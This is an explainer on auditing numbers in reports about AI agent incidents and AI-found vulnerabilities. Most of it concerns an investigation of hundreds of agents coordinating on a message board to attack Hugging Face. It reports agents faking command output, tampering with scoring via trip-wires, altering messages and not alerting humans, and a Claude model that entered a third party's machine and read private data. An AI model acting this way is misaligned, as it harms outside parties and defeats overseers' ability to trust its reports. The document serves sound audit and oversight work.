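The classifier could also have misread the transcripts. When the investigators used the same method to look for agents that considered alerting humans, it returned 10 hits, and they thought only three to six were real. Precision tends to be low for behaviour that rare, so it was probably much higher for the attack, which was more common. By 16:00 on 11 July, most of the communication on the board was about attacking Hugging Face, which also suggests that there were many attackers. This evidence supports "hundreds" better than it supports 700 in particular, and it also relied on AI models to sort the messages. Until somebody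 checks a random sample of transcripts and calculates an uncertainty interval, the 700 is best read as the approximate number of agents that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged.

Percentages need the same care, because the population can change from one sentence to the next. The investigators reported that about 700 of 1,200 agents, just under 60 per cent, joined the attack, but also gave a figure of over 90 per cent. The lower figure covers every agent that used the board that week, including those whose runs ended too early to take part. The higher figure covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, so it is better evidence of what agents did when they had the chance to join.

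The models' shares differ for a similar reason. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts, or about 10 per cent, but about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. If both figures are right, Sol agents on the board were less likely to join the attack than agents running the unreleased model. Applying the 10 per cent figure to the attack would overstate Sol's share by a factor of two.

Combining the two organisations' counts is also risky. Dividing 17,613 actions by 700 attackers gives about 25 actions each, but this average is an unreliable measure of the agents' effort. The actions come from one sandbox's logs and include two days of preparation, while the attacker count comes from a classifier run on transcripts. Some of the 700 may have contributed nothing to the sandbox logs, and some of the recorded actions may belong to agents outside the 700.

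### Checking reconstructed times

Some of the numbers in a report are estimates. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied had approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for the actions in between, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them all with the time and computing power available. The investigators needed those times to tell when agents joined the board and who discovered a technique first, so they estimated them.

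The transcripts contained clues. Whenever an agent ran a command that printed the date, or received a web response with a fresh date on it, the real time appeared in the text. The team used these moments as anchors and spread the steps between two anchors evenly. If an action is step k out of n between anchors at times t₁ and t₂, its estimated time is:

t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose the anchors are at 10:00 and 10:20, with 40 steps between them. The tenth step is then estimated at 10:05. This works well if all the steps take about the same time. If the first step was a command that ran for 15 minutes, the tenth step happened at about 10:16, so the estimate is about 11 minutes too early.

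To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid about 139,000 anchors one at a time, estimated each from the surrounding ones and compared the estimate with the hidden value. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90 per cent of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours.

The team acknowledged that these results make the method look more accurate than it is. Anchors tend to cluster. An agent that checks the clock every few seconds produces a long run of anchors, and each is easy to estimate because its neighbours are so close. An agent that works for three hours without seeing the time produces no test cases from that period, though its actions there are the hardest to date. The test also used only anchors that had another anchor on each side and met a further condition on spacing. Adding a million more cases of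 this kind would have made the error estimate more precise only for easy cases.

The test had another gap because it compared anchors only with other anchors. If the team's script had consistently misread the dates, for example by using the wrong time zone, the hidden value and the estimate would have been wrong by the same amount, and the test would have found no error.

A second test was much smaller but dealt with this problem. The investigators chose 10 anchors and 10 actions between anchors, and asked OpenAI for the true times of all 20. The anchors were accurate to within a few seconds, which is good evidence that the script read the dates correctly. The estimates for the other 10 actions were accurate to within a few minutes. That is less impressive than a median of 12 seconds, but it is probably a better guide to the error on an ordinary action, because the team was testing the kind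 of estimate it needed.

Twenty cases are too few to measure how often large errors happen. If one action in 20 had a time that was hours out, a random sample of 10 would contain none of them about 60 per cent of the time. Neither test covered the start or end of a transcript, because the 10 estimated actions all lay between anchors. In those places the team had to extend the pattern from nearby anchors or use the approximate start and end times. It warned that estimates there, or where anchors were sparse, could be wrong by hours.

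A better large test would hide whole runs of anchors to create gaps as long as the real ones, and report the error separately for short and long gaps. The team could also have asked OpenAI for true times near the beginnings and ends of transcripts, even if that meant asking for fewer from the middle.

A timestamp error of a few minutes barely changes a graph of activity per hour, but it can reverse the order of two events that happened close together. Wijk and colleagues found at least three agents that seemed to have faked command output before the agent whose method became widely known on the message board. They did not know why the earlier methods had not spread. One possible explanation they gave was that the timestamps were wrong and those methods had not come first. Their analysis also placed one case of faked output before the message board existed. They thought this was probably a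 mistake, caused by a transcript in the wrong order, a badly wrong timestamp or the misidentification of something else as tampering.

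## Checking that counted findings are real and as severe as claimed

A recount can confirm how many findings a report lists, but a reviewer has to test them individually to learn how many are real. One test can take a specialist several hours, so reviewers with a long list usually test a sample and use the results to estimate how many of the rest are real.

### One report under review

Suppose an AI tool examines a website where people upload photos and reports that a damaged image file makes the site's image software write outside its allocated memory. The tool rates the flaw critical, on the grounds that an attacker could take over the server.

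The reviewer first checks whether the faulty code is reachable, meaning that an attacker's input can get to it. A tool that tested the image code in isolation may have fed it values that the website would have rejected earlier. The reviewer can trace the path from the upload form to the faulty line, or upload a file and watch which parts of the program run. If the line runs, it is reachable, at least in this version with these settings.

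Reviewers can also dismiss a real flaw because the path to it looks impossible. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The faulty step could run only if one number met two conditions that seemed incompatible. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found that an extreme value could meet both. An attacker could use the flaw to crash machines over a network.

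Next, the reviewer tries to reproduce the memory error by installing the released version of the software on a clean machine and following only the steps in the report. They also try an ordinary image, which should cause no error. If it also causes one, the setup is probably at fault. A success message is weak evidence, because the script that came with the report may print it whether or not the attack worked.

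Good automatic checks exist for memory errors. AddressSanitizer, for example, stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues wrote that such tools perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations. An error reported by one of these tools is strong evidence that the bug exists, but not that an attacker could exploit it. A failed reproduction is weaker evidence than a successful one, since some flaws appear only with particular timing or settings.

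An error is a security flaw only if it lets someone cross a security boundary, meaning that they can do something they aren't allowed to do. A stranger who is only allowed to upload photos crosses one if their upload crashes the server. If the crash happened only when the site's administrator edited a settings file, it wouldn't be a security flaw, because the administrator already controls the server. Reviewers can get this wrong when they don't know whom the software is supposed to trust, which can differ between installations.

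Many reviewers then score severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard. Its base score runs from 0 to 10. It depends on how the attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or another person's help, and how much damage it does. In version 3.1, scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and 0.1 to 3.9 low. The same mistake in the image software could get very different scores, depending on what the reviewer can show:

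| What an uploaded file can do | CVSS 3.1 score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Let anyone take over the server | 9.8 | Critical |
| Let anyone crash the server and keep it down | 7.5 | High |
| Let anyone crash the server, which restarts within seconds | 5.3 | Medium |
| The same brief crash, but only registered users can upload | 4.3 | Medium |

A reviewer who has reproduced only a brief crash can't justify a base score of 9.8, but can't rule it out either, because someone more skilled might turn the same error into a takeover. Carlini and colleagues assessed a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The error was real, but they did not consider it critical because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The base score doesn't account for how many people run the software or how likely anyone is to attack it.

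Finally, the report goes to the maintainers, who look after the software and know which inputs it is supposed to trust. Their acceptance is therefore good evidence that a flaw matters, and it often leads to a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Their refusal is harder to interpret, because a maintainer may turn down a real flaw that affects only a setup the project doesn't support. A reply is much weaker evidence than acceptance. On its dashboard of disclosed vulnerabilities, Anthropic (2026) counts a report as "acknowledged" once the maintainer has responded, whether or not the maintainer agreed.

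### Estimating precision from a sample

Checking 1,000 critical findings at half a day each would take one person about two years. Checking a random sample takes much less time. The reviewer numbers the findings, has a computer pick 60 at random and writes down in advance what counts as a confirmed finding. For a list of critical flaws, a sensible rule is that the flaw must be real and deserve the critical rating.

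Suppose 51 of the 60 hold. The estimated precision is 51/60, or 85 per cent, but a different 60 would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of the sample that held, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 60, the interval is (0.882 ± 0.096) / 1.064, or 73.9 to 91.9 per cent. The reviewer can report that about 850 of the 1,000 findings hold, with a range of roughly 740 to 920. If 85 per cent of a sample of 240 held, the interval would narrow to about 80 to 89 per cent.

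A simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when every sampled finding holds. It gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that after 60 good findings in a list of 1,000, the other 940 were certain to be good too. In that case, the largest plausible share of false findings is about 3/n. If a share e of the list is false, the chance that a random sample of n contains no false findings is about (1 − e)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when e ≈ 3/n. So if all 60 sampled findings hold, about 5 per cent of the list, or 50 in 1,000, could still plausibly be false.

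Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic had sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all proved real. By the 3/n rule, up to about 2.7 per cent of bugs found and screened in the same way could still be false. The team gave this example to show how easy memory errors are to verify. It is much weaker evidence about flaws that no tool can confirm automatically, such as a mistake in the rules for who may see a file.

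Reviewers should sample each severity level separately, because precision can differ a lot between them. In this invented example, the reviewer checks 60 findings at each level:

| Level | Findings reported | Held, out of 60 | Estimated number that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1,000 | 51 (85%) | 850 |
| High | 3,000 | 45 (75%) | 2,250 |
| Medium or low | 6,000 | 30 (50%) | 3,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 6,100 |

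Overall precision is 61 per cent. Pooling the three samples would give 126 out of 180, or 70 per cent, which is too high because critical findings make up a third of the pooled sample but only a tenth of the list. A reviewer who checked only critical findings and applied the result to the whole list would expect 8,500 findings to be correct.

These formulas account only for chance in which findings are sampled. They assume that the reviewer judges each finding correctly and that the findings are independent of one another. If a tool makes the same wrong assumption about one library in 40 reports, those 40 will be right or wrong together, and the real uncertainty will be larger than the formulas give. The reviewer will also be unable to settle some findings in the time available. The reviewer can calculate the result twice, once counting all the unsettled findings as true and once counting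 them as false, and publish both results.

### Checking every item on a short list

When a report lists only five findings, reviewers can check them all instead of sampling. In May 2026, the developers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, received a report that somebody with access to Mythos Preview had generated for them. The model had examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", according to lead developer Daniel Stenberg in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

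After some hours of work, curl's security team confirmed one of the five findings. The team rated this flaw low severity and planned to publish a CVE with the next release in late June. Three others were false positives because they pointed to shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The team considered the fifth an ordinary bug.

Stenberg was amused by the word "confirmed" because only the AI had confirmed the findings. According to the report's note on method, the model re-read the source code for every candidate before recording it. Rereading code can catch a misquoted line, but it's a poor way to discover that the maintainers have already documented the behaviour and don't consider it a flaw.

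Five findings are too few to estimate the model's general precision. The Wilson interval for one out of five runs from about 4 to 62 per cent, and it assumes the five are typical of what Mythos Preview reports elsewhere, which they probably aren't. Developers and outside auditors have searched curl for flaws for years, and several other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. With few real flaws left, the model's precision was probably lower than it would be on less tested code. The model also found no memory-safety flaws in curl, so the automatic checks that work well for memory errors could not have shown whether these five were real.

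The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. On this code, the model was much better at spotting bugs than at deciding which were security flaws. A reviewer who checked only whether the bugs existed would have scored the model highly.

Wijk and colleagues had a similarly short list of 10 hits after searching the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans. Only three to six were real, so the search's precision was between 30 and 60 per cent. This range probably reflects doubt about what counts as considering an alert. One agent, for example, wondered whether to report exposed credentials and decided that this wasn't its task. Another saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but on the agents' own message board. Because the range doesn't come from sampling,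 a Wilson interval would be the wrong tool here.

The investigators concluded that agents very rarely considered telling humans and never did so. That conclusion hardly depends on whether agents considered it in three, six or ten transcripts, because even ten is less than 1 per cent of the total. The uncertainty would matter more in a study of why agents decide against reporting, since about half of its examples might not show agents making that decision.

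In another case, a text search found 351 messages from "trip-wires", scripts that some agents had set up to post a message when the test's scoring program read a certain file. The team expected most of these hits to be false. Agents often set off their own trip-wires by accident, and the wording of a message didn't show whether the agent or the scoring program had triggered it. Comparing the time of each message with the time the agent submitted its task might have separated the two, but the team made only a brief attempt at this category. The 351 messages are therefore best treated as unconfirmed candidates.

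### Anthropic's counts, from finding to fix

In early 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. It had begun reporting them to maintainers, and the first patches were arriving. Anthropic had confirmed the count itself, before many maintainers had seen the reports.

A smaller count from the same period had been checked further. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Those ratings are better evidence than Anthropic's own would have been, because Mozilla develops Firefox and is responsible for its code.

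The claims became much larger in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but acknowledged that they couldn't be certain of the ratings. Their evidence was 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. If the remaining findings showed the same agreement, the team wrote, there would be over a thousand more critical-severity vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

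Anthropic sent the highest-severity bugs to the reviewers first, so the 198 reports they checked were probably not typical of the rest. This is a bigger weakness than the sample size, which is respectable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of findings relied on just 198 manual reviews. If Anthropic had drawn those 198 at random, the confidence interval around 89 per cent would be about 84 to 93 per cent, and it would be almost the same for a list of 2,000 findings as for one of 20,000.

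Results from a larger review were indeed less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for securing important software, appeared on 22 May. Mythos Preview had by then produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those:

- 1,587, or 90.6 per cent, were real.
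- 1,094, or 62.4 per cent, were real and also deserved a high or critical rating.

The list's precision is therefore about 91 per cent for real flaws and about 62 per cent for serious ones. Anthropic used the lower figure for its projection and expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings to be real and serious.

Neither percentage should be applied to the other 17,000 or so candidates, which the model had rated medium or low. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities by that date. The model must have rated the vast majority of those high or critical, so the firms had reviewed at most a few hundred of the medium and low candidates.

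By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard also covered its other Claude models and listed 37,966 candidates. The table separates stages that a single headline number tends to merge. "Replies" are reports that received any response from maintainers.

| Count | Found by the AI | Confirmed by reviewers | Maintainers' response | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, early 2026 | More than 500 high-severity flaws | The same 500, by Anthropic | Reporting had begun | First patches arriving |
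| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Thousands rated high or critical | 198 reports reviewed, 89% with the same severity | Reporting under way | Under 1% of potential flaws |
| Mythos Preview, 22 May | 23,019 candidates | 1,726 of the 1,900 reviewed | 1,451 replies to 1,596 reports | 97 |
| All Claude models, 2 November | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed | 3,635 replies to 5,087 reports | 629 |
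| Mythos Preview on curl, May | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 accepted, at low severity | Release planned for late June |

Outside firms don't check every flaw before it is reported, so the figures in each row aren't successive filters. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November, 3,225 went to them directly, without that check. Some maintainers had asked for findings this way. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives, so 5,087 isn't a count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

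Precision in the November figures is 94.2 per cent, but this uses a generous definition of a true positive. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the outside firm judges the bug real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside what the project tries to protect against. Under that rule, a firm might well have passed some of the curl findings that curl's own team rejected. Anthropic also acknowledges that a firm can wrongly mark a finding as true or false.

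The dashboard also compares the severity ratings of Claude and the outside firms for 1,868 findings. They agreed exactly in 88 per cent of cases, which is very close to the April figure. Agreement was much lower for the 302 findings that Claude rated critical. The firms agreed on only 170 of those, or 56 per cent, and rated 110 of the others high, 8 medium and 14 low. Overall agreement was higher because Claude rated 1,128 findings as high, and the firms agreed on 96 per cent of them.

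Even the 88 per cent is probably too high. By May, reviewers had already found 493 real flaws that did not deserve the high or critical rating the model gave them. The November comparison contains only 57 such cases, although it covers a longer period. Unless the firms later raised hundreds of ratings, most of the 493 must be missing from it. A likely reason is that the comparison includes only findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to serious findings, so flaws that the firms downgraded would often have been left out.

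Outsiders can't yet check any of this for most entries in the ledger, because Anthropic withholds the details until the disclosure period ends. Publishing them earlier would help attackers. Until then, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered the text. When the details come out, readers can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten them since publishing it, but not that the flaw was real.

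### Whether more findings mean less risk

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained in April that the model's 244-page system card, the document describing its abilities and risks, gave no list of CVEs, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. Anthropic has since published versions of all three on its dashboard. The same critic went further in flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), advising companies to ask AI security vendors for reproduction steps and for verified, fixed CVEs instead of finding counts.

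The argument is that finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it. A long list of flaws can even do harm if it takes up the time of the people who would fix them. Anthropic wrote in its May update that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs it had reported by then, 75 had been patched.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. It also conceded that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system. More generally, it argued that public evidence will always lag behind what the models can find, because responsible disclosure takes months.

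The first of these reasons was a good one in May but much weaker by November, because the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 reports that maintainers had received by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes known in November were for those reports, only 39 per cent of them would have led to a known fix. The true share is probably lower, because some of the fixes must have been for later reports, though unannounced patches would raise it. The shortage of people to write and review patches better explains a backlog that has lasted this long.

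On the main point, Anthropic's position is now close to its critics'. On its dashboard, Anthropic describes the number of true positives as only one proxy for impact and the number of patches as a more reliable one, though patches are slow to appear. Counting patches is still an imperfect measure because a patch protects only the people who install it. Before a patch is widely installed, it can help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview can turn vulnerabilities that are known but not yet widely patched into working attacks.

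Fixes come much faster when the people searching for flaws also own the code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a Claude tool on their own software patched over 2,100 in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteer maintainers, according to Anthropic. These counts are a better indication of reduced risk than the 37,966 candidates, but without severity ratings, most of the fixed flaws could still be minor.

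Stenberg also cautioned against comparing tools only by the number of bugs they find. Earlier AI tools had led to more fixes in curl than Mythos Preview did, but they had run first, when there were more bugs and easier ones to find, and a bug can be small or big. He saw no evidence that the new model was enough of an improvement to matter much for curl, and he called the excitement around it primarily marketing. He was just as firm that AI tools in general find security flaws significantly better than traditional code analyzers, and that projects which don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find.

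## Estimating what the first analysis missed

A reviewer could confirm all 50 flaws on an AI tool's list and still not know whether the program contains 60 flaws or 600. The tests in the previous section all start from a reported finding, so they can't show how many flaws the tool missed. Claude could have missed most of the flaws in the code it read and still achieved the 94 per cent precision shown on Anthropic's dashboard.

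To estimate what the first analysis missed, a reviewer needs a separate record of the same kind of event. The reviewer picks events at random from that record and checks whether the analysis found each one. If it found 80 out of 100, it is about 80 per cent complete, at least for the kind of event that the second record covers. For example, if an AI has used a server's logs to list an intruder's logins, the reviewer could sample the intruder's logins from a separate sign-in service and count how many are on the list.

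The comparison has to start from the sign-in records, because picking logins from the AI's list and looking them up in the records would check precision again. Wijk and colleagues noted a similar limit in their database of about 110,000 messages. They had built it from the agents' transcripts, so they couldn't use it to detect missing transcripts.

The two sources also have to be separate in practice. If the analyst used the sign-in records to decide which server logs to read, nearly every sampled login will be on the list. The list will then look complete even if both sources missed the same break-in.

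### The two-reviewer estimate

Sometimes there is no second record, as with the undiscovered flaws in a program. A second reviewer can then search the same code without seeing the first list, and the overlap between the two lists gives an estimate of the total:

total = n₁ × n₂ / overlap

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of true findings on the two lists, and the overlap is the number that appear on both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

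Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second reviewer has found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60 per cent. If the second reviewer found the same share of all the flaws, the total is 24 / 0.6, or 40. Together the reviewers have found 36 different flaws, so about 4 remain.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 15 shared flaws instead of 18, the total would be 48, and about 9 would remain undetected. The overlap comes out too small if the reviewers describe the same flaw differently and nobody notices the match.

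False findings inflate the estimate too, because they lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap. If 6 findings on each list are false and none appears on both, the correct calculation is 24 × 18 / 18, which gives 24 flaws instead of 40. The reviewers have to check both lists before they use the formula.

Checking the lists doesn't help when both reviewers find the same easy cases. Suppose 40 of a program's 100 flaws are easy to find and 60 are hard. Each reviewer finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, or 36 + 6 = 42 flaws. On average, about 32 easy flaws and 1 hard flaw will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53. The reviewers have found 51 different flaws, so they would conclude that about 2 remain, when the true number is 49.

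The formula assumes that a flaw found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Some flaws are nearly always easier to find than others, so the estimate is usually too low and is best read as a minimum. The problem is worse if the reviewers have similar training or use the same tool. If they instead divide the work, so that one mostly reads the login code and the other mostly reads the payment code, they will share few findings and the estimate may be far too high.

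### Testing METR's first set of transcripts

METR and Redwood could compare two records of the July attack, the agents' transcripts and OpenAI's copy of the message board. If the transcripts were complete, the investigators should have been able to trace any message on the board to the agent that wrote it.

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, the vulnerabilities the agents used and the hacked sandbox that served as a staging ground. The investigators saw only these transcripts, so they could not tell from them how many relevant ones OpenAI had left out.

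The list of search terms didn't help much either. It included the text that identified the message board, and a later search for that text alone matched 1,196 transcripts. Searching the same runs for transcripts with any of the listed terms should have returned at least that many. OpenAI presumably narrowed the first set in some other way, perhaps by requiring several terms or by searching fewer runs. To work out what a selection left out, a reviewer needs the exact query and the list of records it searched.

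On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files. An analysis agent tried to trace each message to the agents that wrote and read it, and the team used that context to decide which messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Fifteen did, but the team could find the writers of only three of them among its transcripts.

OpenAI later searched for the same 15 messages more closely and found the writers of six. It also repeated the test on a larger scale, starting with 2,000 random messages and narrowing them to about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face. It traced 25 per cent of those. The Wilson interval shows how much each result could owe to chance:

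| Test of the first 285 transcripts | Attack messages | Writer found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first search | 15 | 3 (20%) | 7 to 45% |
| OpenAI's closer search | 15 | 6 (40%) | 20 to 64% |
| OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 | About 75 (25%) | 20 to 30% |

A sample of 15 was too small to show whether the transcripts covered a tenth of the attack or nearly half of it. It was still large enough for the team's decision, because the whole interval was below 50 per cent, meaning that most of the attack was missing on the first search's figures.

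The closer search made that conclusion less certain, since its interval runs up to 64 per cent. It also exposed a flaw in the test. A message can go untraced because its writer's transcript is missing, or because the search overlooked it in a transcript that was there. The share traced is therefore the product of two others:

share traced = share covered by the transcripts × share of those that the search finds

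If the closer search was right about all six, METR's first search had found at most half of the messages it could have found. OpenAI's larger test probably missed some too, which is why OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent instead of 25. That implies its search found about five in six of the messages. None of the intervals in the table account for missed messages.

The range of 20 to 30 per cent depends on the messages being independent, but one busy agent may have written several of the 300, so the true uncertainty is wider.

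METR's method of selecting the 15 attack messages could have made the coverage look better than it was. The team used context from the transcripts to decide what a message was about, and it had more context for messages whose writers or readers were in its set. It was therefore more likely to misclassify an attack message from an agent it knew nothing about and leave that message out of the test. OpenAI's larger test partly avoided this problem by using only messages that were very clearly about the attack, although such messages may not be typical.

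### What changed in METR's report

The team warned in its 7 August draft that it could be missing important events, because its transcripts seemed to contain a minority of the activity related to the attack. On 12 August, OpenAI sent back its larger test and invited the team to return and examine a more complete set.

For the new set of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues asked for a simple search whose rules they could inspect. OpenAI supplied the 1,196 transcripts that contained the text identifying the board, and the team redid all its graphs and most of its analysis on the enlarged set. The team could now see what agents had been doing when they wrote or read a message, so it could sort messages by project and work out the order of events. It kept some analyses from the earlier visits in the report without rerunning them, marked them in footnotes where it could, and warned that these analyses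 might omit relevant events.

The larger set matters most for claims that something never happened. If only three agents did something, and each had a 30 per cent chance of being in the data, all three would be absent about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34 per cent). If each had a 95 per cent chance, all three would be absent about once in 8,000 times. The finding that no agent alerted a human would have been much weaker if based on the first 285 transcripts.

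### Tracing 100 messages in the larger set

On the third visit, the team repeated the test with 100 new messages from 7 to 13 July. It told the analysis agent to search every transcript exhaustively for where an agent wrote each message, and to try other methods if the first search failed. The agent found the exact action for 93 of them. The team thought it had also identified the agent behind another six, leaving one message unattributed.

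| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had wiped that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the likely author of a script that sent the message, but not when the script sent it | 1 |
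| Found no agent | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 101 |

The table's rows add up to 101, although the team sampled 100 messages. Both the PDF and web versions of the report have this discrepancy. The table has seven messages with a known agent but no known action, compared with six in the text.

One message may be in the table twice. According to a footnote, one of the three messages sent after the end of a transcript came from a script the agent had left running, so it would also fit the row for scripts. The report doesn't confirm that it was counted twice, but the error is too small to affect the conclusion. Adding up the table takes a few seconds and shows which category to ask about.

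Based on the test, the team believed that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90 per cent of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts had gaps. For example, when a reset returned an agent's machine to an earlier state, recent work disappeared from the agent's transcript while its messages stayed on the board. One agent was puzzled to find messages it had sent but did not remember.

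Both conclusions are reasonable best estimates. The first is based on 99 out of 100, which gives an interval of about 94.6 to 99.8 per cent, so the sample doesn't quite rule out a figure just below 95. It also relies on the analysis agent having identified the writer correctly in the six less certain cases. The second is based on 93 out of 100, which gives an interval of about 86 to 97 per cent.

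The team also estimated how much activity the resets had wiped out by working out how long some of them had lasted and assuming the rest were similar, which gave a loss of 7.5 per cent. It thought this was too high and reduced it to 3 to 4 per cent, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't check the adjustment directly. Two of the 100 traced messages fell in a reset, with an interval of about 0.6 to 7 per cent, which includes the reduced estimate and just excludes the original one. This supports the reduction only modestly, because both messages came from the same agent.

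The improvement from about 30 per cent to over 90 is too large for these doubts to overturn, although the two tests measured slightly different things. The first covered messages about the attack, and the second messages on any subject.

### What message tracing could not detect

A sample of messages can estimate the share of messages that the transcripts cover, but the share of agents covered may be very different. Suppose 10 agents post 95 messages each and 50 others post one each. Transcripts of only the 10 busy agents would cover 95 per cent of the messages but 17 per cent of the agents. METR's figure of over 95 per cent is good evidence that it had transcripts of the agents that posted most of the messages. It is weaker evidence about agents that posted once or twice, and no evidence about agents that attacked Hugging Face without posting.

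Some relevant agents may never have used the board. Roughly 100 of the transcripts OpenAI originally selected for signs of intrusion did not match the later search for the board. Some may have fallen outside that search's dates, and others may have mentioned Hugging Face for innocent reasons. Reading a sample would show whether any of these agents took part in the attack without using the board.

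Agents also communicated outside the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this consistent with what they had seen but didn't investigate it carefully. They searched for other channels and found several, but missed one that turned up only in a separate search for agents that tried to delete or change messages. There may be other channels that both searches missed.

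Comparing two records also can't detect an event that is missing from both, and the records may have been altered before anyone compares them.

The classifier can miss deception even when the transcripts are complete. The search for faked command output flagged 96 of the final transcripts, or about 7 per cent. If the share was the same in the first set, about 20 of its 285 transcripts contained faked output that the team's first search for deception missed. The later search also missed the faking by the agent that had founded the message board. Most of the misses probably occurred because the faking was complex and ran in the background, which made it hard for the classifier to track.

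METR's completeness test measured whether the evidence was present, but the team published no similar figure for how much of it the classifier recognised. A reviewer could estimate this by sampling the transcripts that the classifier left unflagged. If the reviewer read 60 of the roughly 1,200 and found faked output in 2, that would suggest about 40 missed cases, so the search would have found 96 out of 136, or 71 per cent. But the interval for 2 out of 60 runs from about 1 to 11 per cent, so the search could have missed anywhere from 11 to 136 cases, and its completeness could be anywhere from 41 to 90 per cent. A useful estimate would need a larger sample, and sampling short stretches would be more practical than reading whole transcripts.

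### Anthropic's missed incident

Anthropic missed an incident because it didn't search all the relevant transcripts. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed 141,006 test sessions in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. In July it disclosed that three models had hacked into three companies' systems. A fourth case came to light on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

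Anthropic had used AI agents for the review because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026) reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts from sessions that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR. Rereading the original 141,006 sessions more carefully would not have uncovered the fourth incident if it wasn't among them.

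Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that the missed incident also occurred in a different hacking exercise from the one in the other three. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test setup stopped it from quitting. It then got into a third party's machine, which it wrongly identified as part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. A reviewer who assumed that any missed incidents would resemble the first three might have kept looking in the wrong exercise.

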